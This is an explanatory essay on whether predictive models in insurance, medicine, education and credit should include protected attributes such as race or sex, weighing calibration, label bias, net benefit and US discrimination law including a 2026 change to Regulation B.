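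The price is then wrong for each area. Where 95% of similar people belong to the first group, the true average risk is 10.5%, but the insurer charges for 15%. Where only 5% do, the true risk is 19.5%. These errors cancel out if the two areas have equal numbers of customers, but otherwise the total premium may not match the total claims. Lindholm and colleagues therefore allow other weights, including ones chosen to make the totals match. Setting A to its average inside a logistic regression gives 14.3% instead of 15%, because it averages the log-odds rather than the risks.

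When the attribute adds nothing to the other features, the discrimination-free price equals the blind one, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative premium that lies between the prices for men and women at most levels of risk but rises above the male price for the riskiest customers. The lawyers Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest the same general approach as one possible remedy for discrimination by proxy. Under this remedy, firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

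Neutralising requires knowing the protected attribute for people in the training data, but not for new applicants. It also requires enough people with similar values of X in both groups. If X almost determines A, the data don't allow b to be separated from g, so the neutralised predictions depend on unreliable estimates.

It also doesn't equalise the groups, since the gap of 2 that comes from X remains. An organisation that wants the same distribution of predictions in both groups, known as demographic parity, has to impose that separately. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this when the model can't see the attribute at prediction time. The most accurate model of this kind that achieves parity has to infer the group from the other features and adjust each prediction according to how strongly they point to one group. In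 their simulation, a simpler method that guesses each person's group and applies a group-specific correction left the original gap in place.

A still stricter requirement is to remove every influence of the attribute, including its effects on the other features. If the attribute has influenced every useful feature, this leaves nothing to predict with. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examine the requirement for college admissions, where race may affect schooling and schooling affects test scores. They prove that, under mild conditions, the only rule that meets one version of it is to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their scores.

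### Why one coefficient matters most near the threshold

So far the outcome has been a quantity, but many decisions depend on whether a predicted probability passes a threshold. Höltgen and Oliver found that including the protected attribute for these decisions can widen the gap between groups more than the data justify.

Logistic regression converts its weighted sum of the features, z, to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A protected attribute with two values adds a fixed amount to z for everyone in one of the groups. The curve is steepest at z = 0, where the probability is 50%, and almost flat at the ends. Höltgen and Oliver give an example in which two people with the same other features have probabilities of 95% and 90%. Their values of z are 2.94 and 2.20, a difference of about 0.75. The same difference raises a probability of 50% to 68%, so a group effect of 5 percentage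 points near the end of the curve becomes 18 points at 50%, where a 50% threshold separates people who are accepted from those who are not.

That would be harmless if the real difference between the groups followed the same curve. Often it doesn't, and the coefficient is then a compromise across all the training data and may fit badly near the threshold. Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York census data, using only education and sex to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

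| Model | Men classified as high earners | Women classified as high earners | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Aware boosted trees | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Blind logistic regression | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

The aware logistic regression classified men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree, but women only if they had at least a master's. Near the threshold, it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, raised the minimum for men by one education level. The gap narrowed from 26.5 to 17.7 percentage points and accuracy rose slightly, so about a third of the original gap came from the shape of the logistic curve. The rest arose because women in the data earned less than men with the same education. The blind model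 does not account for this difference, and because more of the women had advanced degrees, it classified more women than men as high earners.

Accuracy barely changed because the decisions that changed were close calls. Suppose that women are half the population and that one person in ten is a woman with a 45% chance of a positive outcome. Rejecting these women is wrong 45% of the time, and accepting them is wrong 55% of the time. Accepting them instead of rejecting them lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point but raises the share of women accepted by 20 points. Höltgen and Oliver prove that the gap between two groups' acceptance rates can change by at most the share of people whose decisions change divided by the smaller group's share of the population. Here that is 10% divided by 50%, or 20 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how a model treats each group.

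### Results on census and job-seeker data

Höltgen and Oliver then compared aware and blind models on three full datasets. Two come from the US census and cover income (about 1.7 million people) and employment (about 3.2 million). From these they removed either sex or race, with race limited to Black and white. The third covers 69,372 Swiss job seekers, and the models predicted whether each person would be employed for at least six months of the next two years. From this dataset they removed either gender or citizenship. They trained a logistic regression and boosted trees in each setting, and each comparison used the same random split into training and test data.

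The fairness measure is the selection-rate gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people the model classifies as positive. Without the protected attribute, accuracy never fell by as much as 1% and sometimes rose, while the selection-rate gap shrank by 15% to 80%. Removing race from the census models cut the gap by about 20%. Removing sex cut it the most, by about 80%, in logistic regression on the income data and in boosted trees on the employment data.

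A percentage cut in a gap is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the starting gap. Men's and women's actual rates differed by 15 percentage points for high income but only 6 for employment. The choice of model also affected accuracy much more than deleting the attribute did. On the income data, boosted trees were right 82.1% of the time and logistic regression 77.4%.

They also examined a system that Austria's employment service designed to sort job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work and offer expensive training only to the middle group. Its published model gave women a lower score and subtracted more for care duties, which it recorded only for women. It placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest group. Legal and political disputes have kept the system out of use. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built a similar model on the Swiss data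 and assigned people with a predicted chance below 25% to the lowest group.

With boosted trees, the aware model excluded 3.9% of men and 8.3% of women. The blind model excluded 4.5% of men and 6.1% of women, cutting the gap from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6 and lowering the AUC from 0.700 to 0.697. With logistic regression, the gap fell from 0.7 points to 0.2 and the AUC stayed at 0.680. As Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge, a similar AUC does not show that the two models would direct training to the people who benefit most from it, because neither model predicts the effect of training.

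They do not recommend deleting protected attributes by default. They advise building the model both with and without the attribute where possible, and requiring a good reason for using it. They did not compare deletion with methods designed to reduce the gap, such as separate thresholds for each group, so the results show only that a very simple change can have a large effect.

### The argument from calibration

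Corbett-Davies and colleagues judge a model by whether a predicted risk means the same thing for every group, and whether each person gets the best decision given their actual risk. By that standard, a model trained without the protected attribute can serve every group worse than one trained with it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as their main example. A test is worth doing when the risk of disease times the benefit of finding it exceeds the cost of the test, so the risk threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as the test costs, doctors should screen anyone with a risk of at least 2%. The example uses a threshold of 1.5%, which other researchers derived from US screening recommendations. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated risk from age and body mass index in a national survey, with and without race.

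A race-blind model underestimates risk for Asian patients, as Coots and colleagues also found, and overestimates it for white patients. If doctors test everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, the actual risk at that threshold is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. They would fail to test some Asian patients who need a test and would test some white patients who don't. Both groups would do better with the race-aware model.

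A second example is COMPAS, a widely used American tool for predicting reoffending that does not use sex as an input. In data from Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Judges who detain people above a fixed score therefore hold women to a stricter standard, and a tool that used sex could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

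Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove, in a result close to Manski's, that no blind rule gives the best decisions if people with the same blind score still differ in their true risk and some people's risks lie close to the threshold. They accept that the loss may be smaller than expected, and that using race or sex has drawbacks. Race-specific risk scores could encourage false ideas about inherent differences, and sex-specific scores could reduce trust in the courts.

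The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. A blind model narrows the selection-rate gap when it gives the same score to people from different groups whose recorded risks differ, but those shared scores also make it miscalibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject closing the selection-rate gap as a goal for screening. The aware model would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each, doctors would have to use a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans, which would again mean missed cases among Asian Americans and unnecessary tests for white Americans.

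Calibration seems the better standard for screening, where there are enough tests for everyone and each patient gains from an accurate estimate. The selection-rate gap matters more when people compete for something scarce, such as a job or a training place, because selecting one person means rejecting another. An aware model's form limits how well it can be calibrated. The aware logistic regression on the New York data was miscalibrated near its threshold, so a fair test of the argument from calibration would use the aware boosted trees.

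### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both sides depend on the outcome column, which can have label bias, meaning that it misstates what it is meant to measure differently for different groups. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of arrests. Police arrest Black and white Americans at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use, so a model trained on arrests can overestimate how often Black people reoffend.

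In the linear example, label bias would reverse the ranking of the models. Suppose that the group effect g comes entirely from how the outcome was recorded and that the real outcome is 2X, so the real gap between the groups is 2. The neutralised model predicts that gap exactly, the blind model is off by 0.3 and the aware model is off by 1.5. If g is real, the aware model is exactly right, the blind model is off by 1.2 and the neutralised model is off by 1.5.

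A calibration check can't show which of these situations applies, because it compares the predictions with the same recorded outcomes. The analyst needs outside evidence about how the records were made, or an outcome less open to bias. When studying reoffending, some researchers predict arrests for violent crime, which they believe depend less on police discretion than arrests for minor offences do.

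## Models built with and without demographic attributes: results from medicine and education

How far an analyst can trust the outcome column depends on what it records. A cancer recurrence is an event in the patient's body, although someone has to detect and record it, while a hospital admission is a doctor's decision. Researchers in medicine and education have trained models with and without demographic attributes on both kinds of outcome, which partly explains why their results differ.

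### Predicting a health event

After colorectal cancer surgery, doctors check patients regularly for recurrence, and a risk model can help them decide whom to check more often. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built such models from the records of 4,230 patients of a large health system in Southern California (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*). Within three years the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

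The blind model used clinical features such as tumour stage. The aware model added race and ethnicity and let their effect vary with stage. A predicted risk of 5% or more counted as high. The threshold was low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

| Group | False negatives, blind | False negatives, aware | False positives, blind | False positives, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
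| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The model built without race missed recurrences among Hispanic patients almost four times as often as among White patients. Adding race raised the predicted risks of the three minority groups, so the model missed fewer of their recurrences but wrongly flagged more of their patients who had no recurrence. The gap between the best and worst groups in false-negative rates shrank from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, but the gap in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8.

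Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make predictions worse for minority patients. Their calibration results support this conclusion. The model without race overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients, and adding race largely corrected this. The error rates are weaker evidence because the groups are small. For Hispanic patients, the model without race had an error rate of 12.0%, with a 95% interval from 6.0% to 18.6%. Overall AUC was 0.75 with or without race.

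Khor and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group. The gap in false-negative rates fell to 1.2 points, but the gap in false-positive rates rose to 24.1 points and overall AUC fell to 0.73. They suspect that the smaller groups had too few patients for separate models.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

When one error rate falls and the other rises, an analyst needs an exchange rate between them. Net benefit takes that rate from the decision threshold. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, give the usual formula:

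net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

Here t is the threshold and N is the number of people. A doctor who acts at a 5% risk accepts 19 false alarms to catch one case, because one in 20 people with that risk is a case. Each false alarm therefore counts as 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, of a case.

Applying this rate to the colorectal results gives a rough estimate of the effect of adding race. The counts below are the published error rates multiplied by the number of patients in each group.

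| Group | Extra recurrences caught | Extra false alarms | Net effect, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −10 | −102 | −4.9 |
| Black | 1 | 47 | −1.5 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 46 | +1.0 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 5 | 75 | +1.2 |

Khor and colleagues report net benefits, as percentages of the best achievable, that agree with this tally. For Black patients, the model without race scored 72.5% and the model with race scored 70.9%. For Hispanic patients, the model without race scored 65.2% and the model with race scored 66.2%. Checking every Hispanic patient closely, without a model, would have scored 67.5%.

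As Manski argued, an accurate aware model cannot in theory serve patients worse than a blind one. The losses for Black and White patients therefore probably reflect chance or a poor estimate of race's effect in a dataset of this size. Each difference is a few cases among several thousand patients, so this study cannot establish which model is better for patients, although it clearly shows that the blind one is worse calibrated.

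### Predicting a doctor's decision

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used a much larger dataset of 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient, using information available on arrival, such as the main complaint, age and vital signs. The hospital had admitted White patients on 43.4% of visits, Black patients on 28.6% and Hispanic patients on 25.0%.

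Two networks trained from different random starting weights can disagree about individual patients even if they use the same features. To keep this noise out of the comparison, Licoppe and colleagues gave the blind and aware networks the same starting weights and the same order of training data, then repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the predictions.

Accuracy was 0.7675 for both models. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients whom the model flagged, changed a great deal for some groups.

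| Group | Sensitivity, blind | Sensitivity, aware | Average change in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.647 | 0.654 | +1.9 points |
| Black | 0.535 | 0.432 | −3.1 points |
| Hispanic | 0.489 | 0.389 | −5.0 points |
| Asian | 0.580 | 0.545 | −1.2 points |
| Other | 0.584 | 0.552 | −1.0 points |

The paper's abstract gives different changes in probability, such as +3.2 points for White patients and −1.5 for Black patients. Those come from a second analysis in which Licoppe and colleagues duplicated records from the smaller groups until all five were the same size.

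Among Black patients in the test data, the model that included race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it but raised about 774 fewer false alarms. These differences nearly offset each other, so the change was not visible in accuracy. It was not apparent from feature importance either. By SHAP values, race contributed only modestly to the predictions of the model that included it, far less than the main complaint did.

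Licoppe and colleagues split the data by visit rather than by patient, which probably inflates the measured performance of both models. This should affect the comparison between them less, since both used the same split.

### Label bias

The model built with demographic attributes predicted lower admission probabilities for Black and Hispanic patients because they had been admitted less often than White patients with similar recorded symptoms. That gap could reflect a difference in need that the features miss. It could also mean that doctors under-admitted these patients, or that more of them declined to stay. The data do not record whether the doctor or the patient made the decision.

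Suppose 40% of patients in each of two equally large groups need a bed. Doctors admit everyone in the first group who needs one but only three-quarters of those in the second, so the recorded admission rates are 40% and 30%. With no other features, a model that uses group membership predicts 40% for the first group and 30% for the second, while a model without it predicts 35% for everyone.

The model with the demographic attribute matches the records exactly, while the model without it is off by 5 points for each group. But the doctors' mistake made the records 10 points too low for the second group. Measured against need, the model with the attribute is therefore 10 points too low for that group, and the model without it is 5 points too low for both.

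Both Boston models matched recorded admissions fairly well in every group, but that check cannot detect the problem. Licoppe and colleagues recommend leaving race out of such models unless developers first examine its effect. They also recommend using race to audit the models. Their caution seems right for this outcome, although their results do not show that the model without race better reflects patients' needs.

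Health events are less prone to label bias, but it can still affect them. Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment, so a group that had fewer scans could have fewer recorded recurrences. They say such errors could affect their results in an unknown direction.

### Large errors in risk, few changed decisions

Coots and colleagues examined how much a blind model's errors matter to patients when the outcome is sound. They studied three calculators that use race: one for heart disease, which guides statin prescriptions; one for breast cancer, which guides preventive drugs; and one for lung cancer, which guides CT scans. They used the averaging formula to produce versions without race and assumed that the original risks were correct.

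The models built without race as an input were badly miscalibrated. They underestimated heart disease and lung cancer risk for Black people and overestimated breast and lung cancer risk for Asian people. Yet almost everyone received the same recommendation whether or not the model used race.

| Disease | Threshold | Same decision from both models | Gain from using race, per 10,000 people | Benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people |
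|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

One unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has, or would develop, the disease. The last column compares the blind model with never intervening.

The gains are small for two reasons. A decision changes only if the blind and aware risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which is rare. When it does change, the person gains little. The threshold t marks the point of indifference, where the benefits of intervening equal the costs, so the cost of intervening is t units. A person with risk r gains 1 − t if they have the disease and loses t if they don't, and the average is

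r(1 − t) − (1 − r)t = r − t

A person with a 2.3% risk of lung cancer falls below the 2% screening threshold if a model without demographic attributes estimates their risk at 1.8%. The scan they miss is worth only 0.003 units. Including the attributes changed the lung cancer screening decision for about 500 of every 10,000 people in the study. Together they gained 1.76 units, or about 0.0035 each, which means their risks were on average about a third of a percentage point from the threshold.

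The same team's earlier diabetes study found a similar pattern. The models with and without race gave the same screening decision for 84% of Asian Americans and between 93% and 97% of people in the other groups. If a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, using race was worth about $1.50 per person overall and nearly $8 per Asian American. Adding waist size, family history, income and insurance status to the model without race did not remove its miscalibration.

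Rationing changes how much patients gain from a model that uses race. If there were only enough statins for people with a heart disease risk above 12%, everyone near that cut-off would benefit substantially from them, because the point of indifference would still be 7.5%. Someone who wrongly missed out would lose at least 4.5 points of net benefit. In this scenario, using race gained Black patients about 80 units per 10,000 people, on top of about 533 from the race-blind model. Coots and colleagues note that their three calculators support a conversation between doctor and patient, not rationing, but that rationing is common in medicine.

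They also warn that their conclusions might not hold if label bias causes the difference between groups, because using race could then make the errors worse. Two units per 10,000 people is a small average gain, but it amounts to 2,000 units in a population of 10 million.

Leaving out a demographic attribute can harm one group even when places are not limited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used British data on 477,558 people, 94% of them white, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a predicted risk above 15% would be offered a programme to improve diet and exercise. Among Asian participants, the model that included ethnicity produced a gain equivalent to 55 people per 10,000 staying free of diabetes, compared with offering the programme to nobody. Leaving out ethnicity reduced that gain by 32 per 10,000, more than half. In a second model, for lung cancer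 screening, leaving out neighbourhood deprivation made no meaningful difference.

### Race as a correction for poor records

Including race may also improve a model because the other features are less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms* that adjusting for race can help correct for racial disparities in data quality.

Suppose that 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have a relative with a particular disease. These people have a 10% risk of the disease and everyone else has a 2% risk, so the overall risk is 3.6% in both groups. Family history records are complete in the first group, but in the second, half of the people with an affected relative have no family history on file because nobody asked or the relative was never diagnosed.

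People with a blank record now have a 2% risk in the first group and an average risk of about 2.9% in the second, where 90 of every 100 people have a blank record and 10 of those 90 have an affected relative. A model built without the group attribute gives everyone with a blank record about 2.5%. If the threshold for screening is 2.7%, that model would recommend screening for none of them, while a model built with the attribute would recommend it for those in the second group.

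The groups in this example have the same biology and the same overall risk, so race is useful to the model only as an indicator of how reliable the recorded family history is. Collecting better family histories would make race unnecessary. Until then, deleting it would leave the second group with the worse estimates.

### Replacing race with a more specific measurement

UTICalc estimates the risk that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection and recommends collecting urine by catheter, an uncomfortable procedure, if that risk is 2% or more. The 2018 version used five yes-or-no features, including whether the child was Black. In 2022 its developers replaced race with two other features, a previous urinary tract infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours. Overall sensitivity stayed at about 95% and specificity, the share of uninfected children whom the tool correctly clears,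 at about 35%.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model. Sensitivity was more equal between Black and other children in the new version. Among 112 Black children, it recommended catheter testing for 27 who would not have been tested under the old version, and dropped the recommendation for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and dropped it for 35.

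Anderson and colleagues then modelled what would happen to the children afterwards, including urine results, antibiotics, resistant infections and costs. Average expected utility hardly changed, at 0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without it. The gap in utility between the groups halved, but the change was not statistically significant. They conclude that equal error rates do not guarantee better or fairer outcomes. Their utilities are based mainly on what insurers or patients pay, so they may undervalue pain and distress. The model without race also had two added clinical features, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of deleting race.

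The best-known changes concern kidneys and hearts. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and older equations adjusted the estimate for race. Critics worried that the adjustment lowered Black patients' priority for transplants. The race-free equation now in wide use dates from 2021. However, the studies that Khor and colleagues cite found that race-free estimates were too low by different amounts for Black and White patients, and that they understated the difference between the two groups' risks of kidney failure and death.

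Developers trained new models without race to produce the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart risk. Coots and colleagues prefer this approach to averaging race out of an old calculator.

By 2026 the direction of clinical practice was fairly clear, but researchers still disagreed about whether models should include race. In May, Anderson and colleagues described the consequences of including or excluding race as uncertain, and in August, Licoppe and colleagues called the use of race in clinical AI an ongoing debate. The evidence supports replacing race with a specific measurement when one can serve the same purpose, but gives less support to deleting race and leaving the other features unchanged.

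### Predicting which students will drop out

Colleges use prediction models to find students who may need help. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested such models at a large American public university, using records of 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online. The models used first-term records to predict whether a student would return a year later. One version, called "aware", also used four attributes: gender, whether the student belonged to an underrepresented minority, whether the student was the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. They tested the models on the newest intake of students, as a college would in real use.

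| Students | Accuracy, blind | Accuracy, aware | Dropouts found, blind | Dropouts found, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 75.6% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| On campus | 83.9% | 83.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

These figures are for boosted trees, and logistic regression gave similar results. The campus models were barely more accurate than predicting that everyone would return, which would have been right 83.1% of the time.

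Yu and colleagues found that the four demographic attributes added little to dropout prediction mainly because, on their own, they explained almost none of the variation in dropping out, although dropout rates differed somewhat between groups. The fact that some attributes could be inferred from the other features was only a small part of the reason, since those features predicted gender moderately well but the other three attributes poorly.

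Adding demographic attributes changed how the models ranked students by dropout risk. Online students with high financial need dropped out more often than other online students (45.8% against 40.5%), but including the attributes moved them down the risk list by an average of 60 places out of 6,939 and moved the others up by about 105. The model without the attributes had apparently overestimated the risk of high-need students, given their academic records. Yu and colleagues call the new order slightly fairer because it narrows the gap in predicted risk between the two groups.

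Whether the change helps students in need depends on what the college does with the list. If a high rank counts against a student, for example in an admissions decision, the change helps. If a high rank brings tutoring or a call from an adviser, the change makes students in need slightly less likely to get that help.

### Demographics add little once a student has a record

In 2024 Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, in *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, examined the same question by training models on four public datasets, using demographic features alone, study records alone (past grades and activity), or both. The table shows the results for boosted trees. The first two rows give the typical error, where lower is better. The other rows give the F1 score, where higher is better. It combines the share of true cases the model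 finds with the share of flagged cases that are true.

| Dataset | No features | Demographics only | Study records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian engineering students (error) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| Portuguese secondary pupils (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Pupils on an online system, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan (F1) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Adults on British online courses (F1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

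Demographics alone predicted results much better than guessing in two of the four datasets, but they added almost nothing in any of them once the model had study records. In *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, a 2023 paper on the same datasets, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that study records already reflect the effects of demographics. For example, a student who works long hours to pay for college has less time to study, which has already lowered the student's grades and activity by the time anyone trains a model. Some earlier studies found that demographics matter more when a student has little academic history, so the result may not apply to predictions at admission.

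Boosted trees trained on both demographic and other features still used the demographic ones, which accounted for between 8% and 26% of total feature importance. Cohausz and colleagues also report that removing demographics changed the predicted class for 33% of the British students. This figure overstates the effect of removing the features before training, because they dropped the demographic terms from a model that they had already trained. Retraining would have let the other features partly compensate.

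Removing the demographic columns did little to close the gaps between groups. Cohausz and colleagues divided the lowest group's rate of positive predictions by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. This ratio rose from 0.79 to 0.82 for the British courses and stayed at 0.90 for the Colombian students. It rose most, from 0.42 to 0.59, in the smallest dataset, which has 480 pupils. In the Portuguese data, the gap between pupils with short and long journeys to school widened, much as in the linear example where a blind model exaggerated a difference.

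### The argument about demographic predictors in education

Yu and colleagues recommend including demographic attributes even though they add no accuracy. They argue that leaving them out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology, which ignores the unequal conditions students face. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues replied in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) that developers should normally keep demographics out of the model and use them to check it.

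They accept that leaving race out of a model can encourage staff to blame students for the effects of discrimination. But a dashboard that lists race as a reason a student is at risk could be worse. An adviser can act on frequent absences but not on a student's race, and staff who see race listed may conclude that the school can do nothing or that the student's culture is at fault.

Label bias is a more direct concern. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 study that predicted course grades better after adding an unnamed demographic feature. When asked at a conference, the researchers said it was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group had received lower final grades. Including race improved the prediction by reproducing what appears to be the instructors' bias. Telling those instructors that these students were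 at higher risk would have done little to help.

Broad demographic categories also fit some people badly. Nearly 40% of students whom Seattle's schools classify as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so an average for the whole group may describe few of them well. A model that relies heavily on demographics may rate a failing student from a wealthy white family as low-risk, and the student may then miss out on support.

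A weaker argument from Baker and colleagues is that adding a feature such as homelessness can hide the role of something a school can change, such as attendance. Homelessness affects both attendance and graduation, so if the analyst leaves it out, the weight on attendance absorbs part of the effect of homelessness (the omitted-variable bias described earlier). The dashboard then overstates how much better attendance would help a homeless student. Including homelessness in training and withholding it from the display, or neutralising it afterwards, would avoid both problems.

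Cohausz and colleagues agree with Baker and colleagues that demographic attributes should be removed, but caution that removing them does not make a model fair. They also claim that if demographics help to predict an outcome, the outcome must be biased. That is too strong if "biased" means wrongly recorded, because a student who has less time to study may really learn less, and an accurate grade would reflect that. The unfairness is then in the student's circumstances, and the grade is a reason to offer help.

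Baker and colleagues think demographic predictors are less risky when the stakes are low or when students themselves see the prediction and make the choice, for example about which colleges to apply to. In other cases, they ask developers to justify each use and test for harm, rather than proposing a ban.

### Questions to answer before deciding

An analyst who is free to choose and legally allowed to use the attribute can settle most cases by training one model with the attribute and one without it, then working through these questions.

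1. Does the outcome record an event or someone's decision? If it is a decision, look for a second outcome that depends less on judgement. For emergency admissions, that might be an unplanned return to hospital within a few days.
2. At the same blind score, do the groups have different recorded outcomes? If not, the attribute adds little and deleting it costs little. If they do, find out whether the cause is a real difference in risk, a biased outcome or a feature that someone records less reliably for one group.
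3. How many decisions change, and how far from the threshold are the people affected? Calculate net benefit for each group, and compare both models with treating everyone and treating no one.
4. Does the threshold mark the point of indifference, or does it reflect a shortage? Under a shortage, an error in ranking costs the person more, and someone else takes the place.
5. Does a high score bring help or a burden, and who will see the reasons for it?
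6. Could a specific measurement, such as a previous infection, replace the attribute?
7. Does each group have enough cases to estimate its risk? The colorectal study had only about 60 recurrences among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, so an apparent gain or loss of a few cases could easily be chance.

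## What the law forbids as an input and what an audit needs

An analyst can compare a model trained without a protected attribute to one trained with it only if the law allows the comparison and someone has recorded the attribute. Discrimination law often restricts using the attribute and sometimes restricts recording it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by charging women more for a loan. It includes deliberately using a neutral-looking rule as a stand-in for the attribute, such as refusing applicants from certain postcodes in order to exclude Black families. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than another without a good enough justification, even if the disadvantage is unintended.

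The Supreme Court established disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance.

A race column in a model's inputs is direct evidence of disparate treatment, so the cautious response is to delete it. But to show that a model has a disparate impact on a group, or that another model would disadvantage that group less, an analyst has to know who belongs to it.

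Acting on the results of such a test can also be risky. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. The ruling still let employers consider, when designing a test, how to make it fair to everyone. Auditing a model and changing it before use therefore seems safer than overriding its decisions afterwards, although the case was about employment and did not involve a predictive model.

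### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the Act's detailed rules, Regulation B. The latest amendments, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), keep a long-standing rule that a statistically sound credit scoring system may use age as a variable, but no other protected attribute. This rules out an aware model that uses race or sex. It also casts doubt on the neutralised model, which uses the attribute in training but not in scoring.

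The scoring system may use age, but it may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, which Regulation B defines as someone aged 62 or over. It must give elderly applicants at least as many points for age as the lender's experience justifies, and at least as many as the most favoured younger age group gets. If a scorecard gives 10 points to people under 30, 25 to those aged 30 to 49 and 40 to those aged 50 to 61, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 40. Boosted trees trained on age could easily learn to lower scores after 62, so the analyst has to constrain them.

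Regulation B's treatment of disparate impact changed in 2026. Since 1977, the regulation had recognised an "effects test" based on Griggs, under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The exception was a practice that met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test, and it issued the final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

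The CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes and, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no wording about effects. It also fears that lenders will consider race to even out their results. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that told courts to follow Griggs in applying the Act, and two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims.

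At least two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed theirs on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the legal centre that helps to represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second.

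Under the new rule, using a neutral feature is illegal only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected attribute. This leaves out the most common case, in which a blind model relies on a proxy that nobody intended. The rule is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps it. The CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence proves discrimination.

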